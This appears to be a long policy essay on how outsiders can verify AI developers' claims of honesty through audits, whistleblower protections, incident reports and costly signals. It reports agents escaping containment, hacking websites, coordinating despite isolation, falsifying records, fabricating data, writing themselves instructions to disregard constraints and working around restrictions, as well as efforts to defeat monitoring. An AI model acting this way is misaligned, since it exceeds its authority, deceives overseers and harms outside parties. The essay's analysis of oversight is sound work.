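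Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The miscounted answer was a small error, but nobody could have found it from the company's summary alone.

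Another review, published in October, was much more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They could judge whether its reasoning was coherent, but not whether its facts were correct. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

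Anthropic has loosened its terms for independent evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic also said that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

The most thorough check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, which assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted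 free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible because the document was about how to make AI research faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It could not always describe that material, because some descriptions would have revealed the confidential information.

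The remaining public evidence is weaker than METR's conclusion. Much of it comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case, and suggests that Congress should obtain the full report. Until it does, the public cannot check that evidence and has to rely on METR, which is more credible here than Anthropic because it has no shares to sell.

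METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's best estimate in the private version of the report was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that calling it roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

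The public sentence understated the acceleration and left out a doubt that Anthropic had written down, but it is hard to call it a lie because it matched the company's best estimate. The doubt mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low. METR published the review five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. The review may have hastened that admission, though Anthropic had begun preparing investors for it before the review appeared.

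### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The report also describes a separate assessment of how the agents behaved, on which OpenAI worked with the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days the investigators spent at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could redact any non-public information. Fortune (2026) incorrectly gives the period as July 7 to 13, though nearly all the records the investigators read came from the later dates.

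OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, or records of what individual agents did and wrote, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. That cooperation greatly improved the report, but it depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and a company with more to hide could have refused to provide more than the first set.

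The investigators could not question the experimental model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had too many transcripts to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the other agents in the attack, to analyze them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how this kind of oversight could deteriorate as AI systems work alone on longer tasks.

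OpenAI had a right to redact, but the report still included findings that reflected badly on the company. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of their own records.

But Wijk and colleagues did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims. Their independent report therefore does not settle California's accusation that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and containment. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended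 to create unauthorized message boards since at least May, which may be relevant to the state's case. The report includes this in a footnote but does not give the date when the researchers learned it, which would help show whether OpenAI ignored the warning signs or missed them.

METR and Redwood later examined part of what the August investigation had left out. METR reports that an employee from each organization spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new weaknesses, which they described in October. A METR employee had spent three weeks on similar work at Anthropic in March, with similar results. Exercises like these come closest to auditing a company's claim that it monitors its agents. They show that the claim is a weaker assurance than it sounds, but not that either company lied, because a monitor can cover every agent and still miss what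 a clever one does.

Investigators who take no money from an AI company can still depend on it for future invitations. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next incident, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

Companies that never invite outside testers avoid this kind of scrutiny. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, but not xAI, which broke its promise to publish a safety framework on time. Four of the listed companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally.

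### Checks that companies cannot decline

Illinois will be the first American state to make outside audits mandatory. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315, which the governor signed in July, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Developers will probably release several generations of models before then. The audits may also be as vague as the frameworks they check.

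The European Union already has stronger powers. The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, far above the limits in the state laws.

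The Commission may soon use these powers. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as this month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked them by mid-October how they test and contain their models, according to another Next Web article, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and therefore does not apply to such tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers do not cover the part of the business that outsiders find hardest to see. Opening an investigation would not establish that either company broke the law.

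The US government has no comparable power, though three major proposals from members of Congress would create one. The news site Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
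- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of them is law. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act might see much of what METR saw at Anthropic, but a company could not end their access.

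### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Requiring audits does not ensure that auditors are honest. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, which gave the auditor a reason to please it.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

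- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount overall, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

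Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Because these were the same firms, the difference must have come from their incentives rather than their character. A frontier developer could likewise hire an auditor with an excellent reputation and still get a flattering report.

The experiment does not show which of the changes mattered most, and some would be hard to copy for AI audits. A second team can remeasure a smokestack's emissions and compare the two numbers, but two competent auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Random assignment would also be difficult because few organizations can assess a frontier model. Back-checking looks more practical, since a second team could rerun a random sample of an auditor's tests or read a random sample of the transcripts the auditor relied on.

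METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment from AI companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need their fees to survive. But the companies still decide whether to give it access and what it may publish, whereas auditors in Gujarat could not lose their next job by displeasing a factory.

### How much a passed audit should raise belief

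The value of an audit depends mostly on how often the auditor would pass a false claim. In the earlier example, a reader who thought a company was deceptive and careless assigned a probability of 0.66 to its claim that it monitors all its agents. Suppose an auditor now checks that claim. Strict and lenient auditors both pass 95% of true claims, but a strict auditor passes 30% of false ones and a lenient auditor passes 80%. These figures are also invented.

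The chance that the claim is true and the strict auditor passes it is 0.66 × 0.95 = 0.627. The chance that it is false and the auditor passes it is 0.34 × 0.30 = 0.102. After a pass, the reader's belief should rise to 0.627 / (0.627 + 0.102), or about 0.86.

| Auditor | Belief before | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Lenient | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

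The lenient auditor's approval gives this reader almost no reason to believe a company's claim. A company that wants to be believed should therefore prefer the strict auditor if its claim is true and people can tell the two auditors apart.

The calculation assumes that, given whether the claim is true, the auditor's verdict does not depend on anything else that led the company to make it. This assumption fails if the company deceives the auditor in the same way as the public. If the company has doctored its monitoring logs and the auditor reads only those logs, the auditor would pass a false claim about as often as a true one. The reader's belief should then stay at 0.66, however strict the auditor is with honest companies.

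A company can also weaken an audit by controlling what is published. Suppose it secretly hires three strict auditors who work independently of one another, then publishes only one favorable report. The chance that at least one auditor passes a false claim is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A reader who knew about this practice should raise their belief in the claim only to 0.75 after seeing the report. METR's right to disclose redactions guards against a milder form of this selective publication, but readers would also need to know about any unpublished audits.

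### Grading the audits

Readers cannot do even a rough calculation of this kind if every check has the same label. METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1 and its eleven weeks at Anthropic were both independent assessments, but they gave very different grounds for belief. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish such checks. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

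No public check has come near the highest level. METR said that the practices it used for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review. METR's access to Anthropic has since grown a great deal, but an evaluator that relies on a company's own data systems may still see only what the company recorded.

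A company with a history of deception needs a higher level of audit than one with a clean record, because a basic audit relies on the company's honesty. Higher levels cost more and give outsiders more company secrets to protect. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the intruders reached nothing sensitive.

Defined audit levels would also make it harder to exaggerate an audit. Evolv could call a test "fully independent" partly because the phrase has no agreed meaning. A developer that claimed an audit at a defined level would be making a statement of fact, and a regulator could check whether the auditor had the access that level requires.

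## Whistleblowers, incident reports and costly actions as evidence of honesty

No frontier developer has yet had an audit that could withstand deliberate deception, so outsiders also judge a company's honesty by whether it lets employees speak, reports its own failures, and gives up time or money for safety. A dishonest company can do some of these things too, so some are much stronger evidence than others.

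### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that is harder or more expensive for a dishonest company than for an honest one. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) to explain how employers can recognize productive workers when every applicant claims to be one. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to everyone else. The effort of getting a degree is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for productive workers and 1.5 for unproductive workers, who find studying harder. Since a degree raises pay by 1, only productive workers gain from getting one, so employers can rely on degrees to identify them.

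If a degree took every worker the same effort and was worth getting, they would all get one, and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart. Even a large sacrifice by an AI company can be poor evidence of honesty for the same reason. If an honest company and a dishonest one both stop training a model for six weeks, they lose the same amount of time. The delay distinguishes them only if the honest company values the safety work it does in that time, or if the dishonest one could not fake the delay without getting caught.

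Letting employees speak freely is a better signal of honesty. Any company that does so risks leaked trade secrets and unfair complaints, but a dishonest company also risks somebody exposing its lies.

### What insiders can reveal

If an engineer switched off the monitoring for a weekend and left no record, colleagues might know, but neither a model test nor an audit would reveal it. Employees may also know what executives had heard before giving an assurance, which often determines whether a false assurance was a lie or a mistake. OpenAI's own researchers, for example, told outside investigators about the earlier message boards.

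SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the act covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for disclosing that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. Violations include materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

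Developers must tell employees about these rights, and large developers must also give them a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. A covered employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to order the company to stop, and can also use any remedies that other laws provide.

The protection has large gaps. It does not cover contractors, although a contractor hired to attack a model may know as much about its dangers as anyone on staff. It also leaves out employees in other jobs, such as an engineer who notices that a monitor is off. California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer when reporting a violation of law, but not when reporting a danger that is legal. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

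### OpenAI's exit agreements and the October dismissals

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents with such terms and his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity, and it released most former employees from the agreements that month.

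OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements made its former employees' silence almost useless as evidence that nothing was wrong. The agreements did not prove that OpenAI was concealing a danger, because companies with little to hide also use such terms.

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to the Straits Times article *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI said they had violated its rules on handling sensitive information, CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

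The researchers replied with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was being fired for how he communicated with METR. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that the company had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation." OpenAI answered on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation that found a breach of trust. The company did not say what information the three had mishandled.

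*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, sets out the critics' case. The three writers describe themselves as people who have worked inside a frontier lab and who help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. They point out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. They also give more of the researchers' side. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations."

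Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce that rule mainly because it dislikes what the researcher says. It would help to know what the three researchers shared, and whether OpenAI had overlooked similar lapses by employees who did not deal with evaluators. Until those facts are known, retaliation remains a disputed press allegation. Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 might not help them, because METR is not among the recipients named in the law.

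The researchers said they feared that the company's statements about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking up. If so, silence from inside OpenAI is now weaker evidence that its assurances are true, whatever the reason for the dismissals. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reader thinks an assurance is 80% likely to be true, an employee would expose a false one 60% of the time, and nobody would denounce a true one. If nobody comes forward, the reader's belief should rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4), or about 91%. If fear cuts the chance of exposure to 20%, it should rise only to about 83%.

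### When companies report their own failures

The public learns about AI systems' misbehavior mostly from what companies choose to publish. Mayer Brown explains that SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A company may therefore never have to report an agent that breaks into a website but hurts nobody. The state's annual summary will also not name the companies.

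OpenAI promised disclosure rules after outside researchers drew attention to conduct it had not reported. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed its agents' activity on outside websites and promised a framework for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

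It published the framework on September 16, along with six new incidents. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs. They included these:

- An unreleased model added unauthorized instructions to the summaries it wrote for itself during long tasks. Some told it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
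- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide its mistakes and invent missing data.
- An internal model looking for earnings figures found an exposed access key on a public website and used it. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up.
- Unreleased models uploaded data to temporary file-hosting services so that they could cite it as a source.

Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the 27 summaries, so reporting them is better evidence of candor than acknowledging the wiki posts a day after someone else described them. It is still only moderate evidence, because a company just caught withholding one incident might publish several less damaging ones to look open.

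On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents on federal websites from the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one, agents took freely available information from the SEC and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Koch quotes Altman's response to criticism of the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

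Anthropic's July disclosure was better evidence of honesty. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude models had escaped from misconfigured test environments. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so a dishonest company could probably have kept quiet without being found out. However, OpenAI's troubles that month may have given Anthropic a reason to do the review.

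In September, Anthropic published a fuller account in which it described Claude's actions as "misaligned", whereas its letter to Congress had blamed the test setup. It also released a transcript from a follow-up experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked even after researchers had changed the scenario to make it clearer that the targets were real. In the same account, Anthropic said that Claude had never tried to hide its actions and that such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use. The admissions are more credible because they hurt Anthropic, but the reassurances need separate evidence, even though they appeared in the same document.

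On October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

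A late report can mean that a company hid an incident or that it failed to notice one. Failing to notice is less dishonest, but a company that takes weeks to discover that one of its agents sent a message to the police cannot be monitoring its agents very closely, which casts doubt on its other assurances.

Selective reporting is harder to detect than late reporting, because readers can't see the incidents a company left out. The gap California alleges between OpenAI's private and public counts of loss-of-control incidents shows how many a company might omit. Companies could reduce this doubt by publishing the total number of incidents under a fixed definition, so that an auditor or employee could contradict a false total.

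Most of these reports also admit to weak controls rather than dishonesty, and the experiments on apologies suggest that people forgive incompetence more readily. OpenAI's acknowledgment that it had not disclosed the wiki incident was therefore more damaging to the company than most admissions, but by then OpenAI had little choice.

### A delay, a pause and a shelved model

In autumn 2026, both leading American developers gave up something for safety, by their own account.

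| Action | What it cost | Can the company reverse it? | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays training its next model from November to at least January | Six weeks or more, in a close race | Yes, at any time | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, announced September 25 and lifted October 1 | Less than two weeks of training time and one abandoned training run | It has already resumed training | Mainly staff |
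| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | A planned October release | Yes, and it released a later version in November | Anyone can see that the model is not on sale; only insiders know why |

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model, by six weeks. In his essay, Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Many things move a share price, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, but it does suggest that a company could make such an announcement for the publicity.

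Some investors may already have known about the delay Amodei described. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), dated October 26, reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that the purpose was to protect the model from theft, one of the reasons Amodei later gave. It isn't clear whether this was the same delay he described. If it was, his claim is more credible than if it had appeared only in an essay, because Anthropic could owe investors money for a material falsehood in a prospectus.

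An outsider could still wonder whether Anthropic gave up anything. Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the six weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on employees who know the original schedule and feel safe enough to talk.

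Moving staff is harder to fake. According to Nolan, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Hundreds of people would know if this were untrue. The METR team with employee-like access could also check both claims, and its confirmation would be stronger evidence than another essay by Amodei.

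The delay may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

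The same group has a higher opinion of Anthropic's experimental promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. It predicts that if Anthropic kept this up as AI came to automate research, the waits would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. All these estimates are very uncertain. They also measure only the benefit to the public, so an action could require enough sacrifice from Anthropic to show sincerity and still make almost nobody safer.

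Anthropic's longer record is mixed. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it does not, and that sometimes it has no real choice. A week after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum. After its July incidents, Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) indicates that the public learned of this only in September. A company that paused purely for publicity would probably have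 announced it sooner.

OpenAI paused training in September after an agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and that the company decided to abandon that training run and start a new one. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services for developers kept running, so the pause cost the company little immediate revenue.

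The pause is decent evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but weak evidence that it tells the truth, because a dishonest company might have paused too. After the Hugging Face incident, another escape could have brought lawsuits, and even executives who cared only about profit would have wanted to close the gap.

By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model it could have sold. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont describes a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the model at all.

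Outsiders cannot tell how good GPT-6.1 Astra was. If it was barely better than the model already on sale, OpenAI gave up little by holding it back. The timing was also convenient, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported the decision first, so OpenAI may not have planned it as publicity.

### Promises that someone else can enforce

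OpenAI and Anthropic can resume training whenever they like, and Anthropic has already dropped an earlier promise to pause. Politicians have not made such promises much harder to break. Koch notes that Trump called the commitments in the September White House accord "morally binding", which means nobody can sue a company for breaking them.

In October 2025, OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have tried to stop it. To win their consent, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that left its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. Under the memorandum, the business's directors must consider only the nonprofit's mission when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release.

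Some of these terms are easy to check. The Foundation had a year to appoint a director who was not also on the business's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, grades this as meeting the minimum requirement but not its intent, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

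Other terms are vaguer. The Foundation must give its safety committee proper staff and resources, and the critics question whether it has done so. They also complain that OpenAI has removed safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams over about two years. None of this necessarily breaches the agreement, since OpenAI could argue that other teams do the same work.

A binding promise can be a very good costly signal, because it burdens a company that doesn't mean to keep it much more than one that does. OpenAI's agreement is a weaker signal, since the company needed the attorneys general to allow its restructuring and might have signed regardless of its intentions. But the agreement is useful even to people who distrust OpenAI, because California can go to court if the company breaks it.

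Such terms deter a company more when a breach is more likely to be exposed. Suppose breaking a promise would earn a company $500 million and exposure would cost it $2 billion. If the chance of exposure is 40%, the expected cost of breaking the promise is $800 million, so the company does better to keep it. If employees are afraid to talk and the chance falls to 20%, the expected cost drops to $400 million, which is less than the company would earn by breaking the promise.
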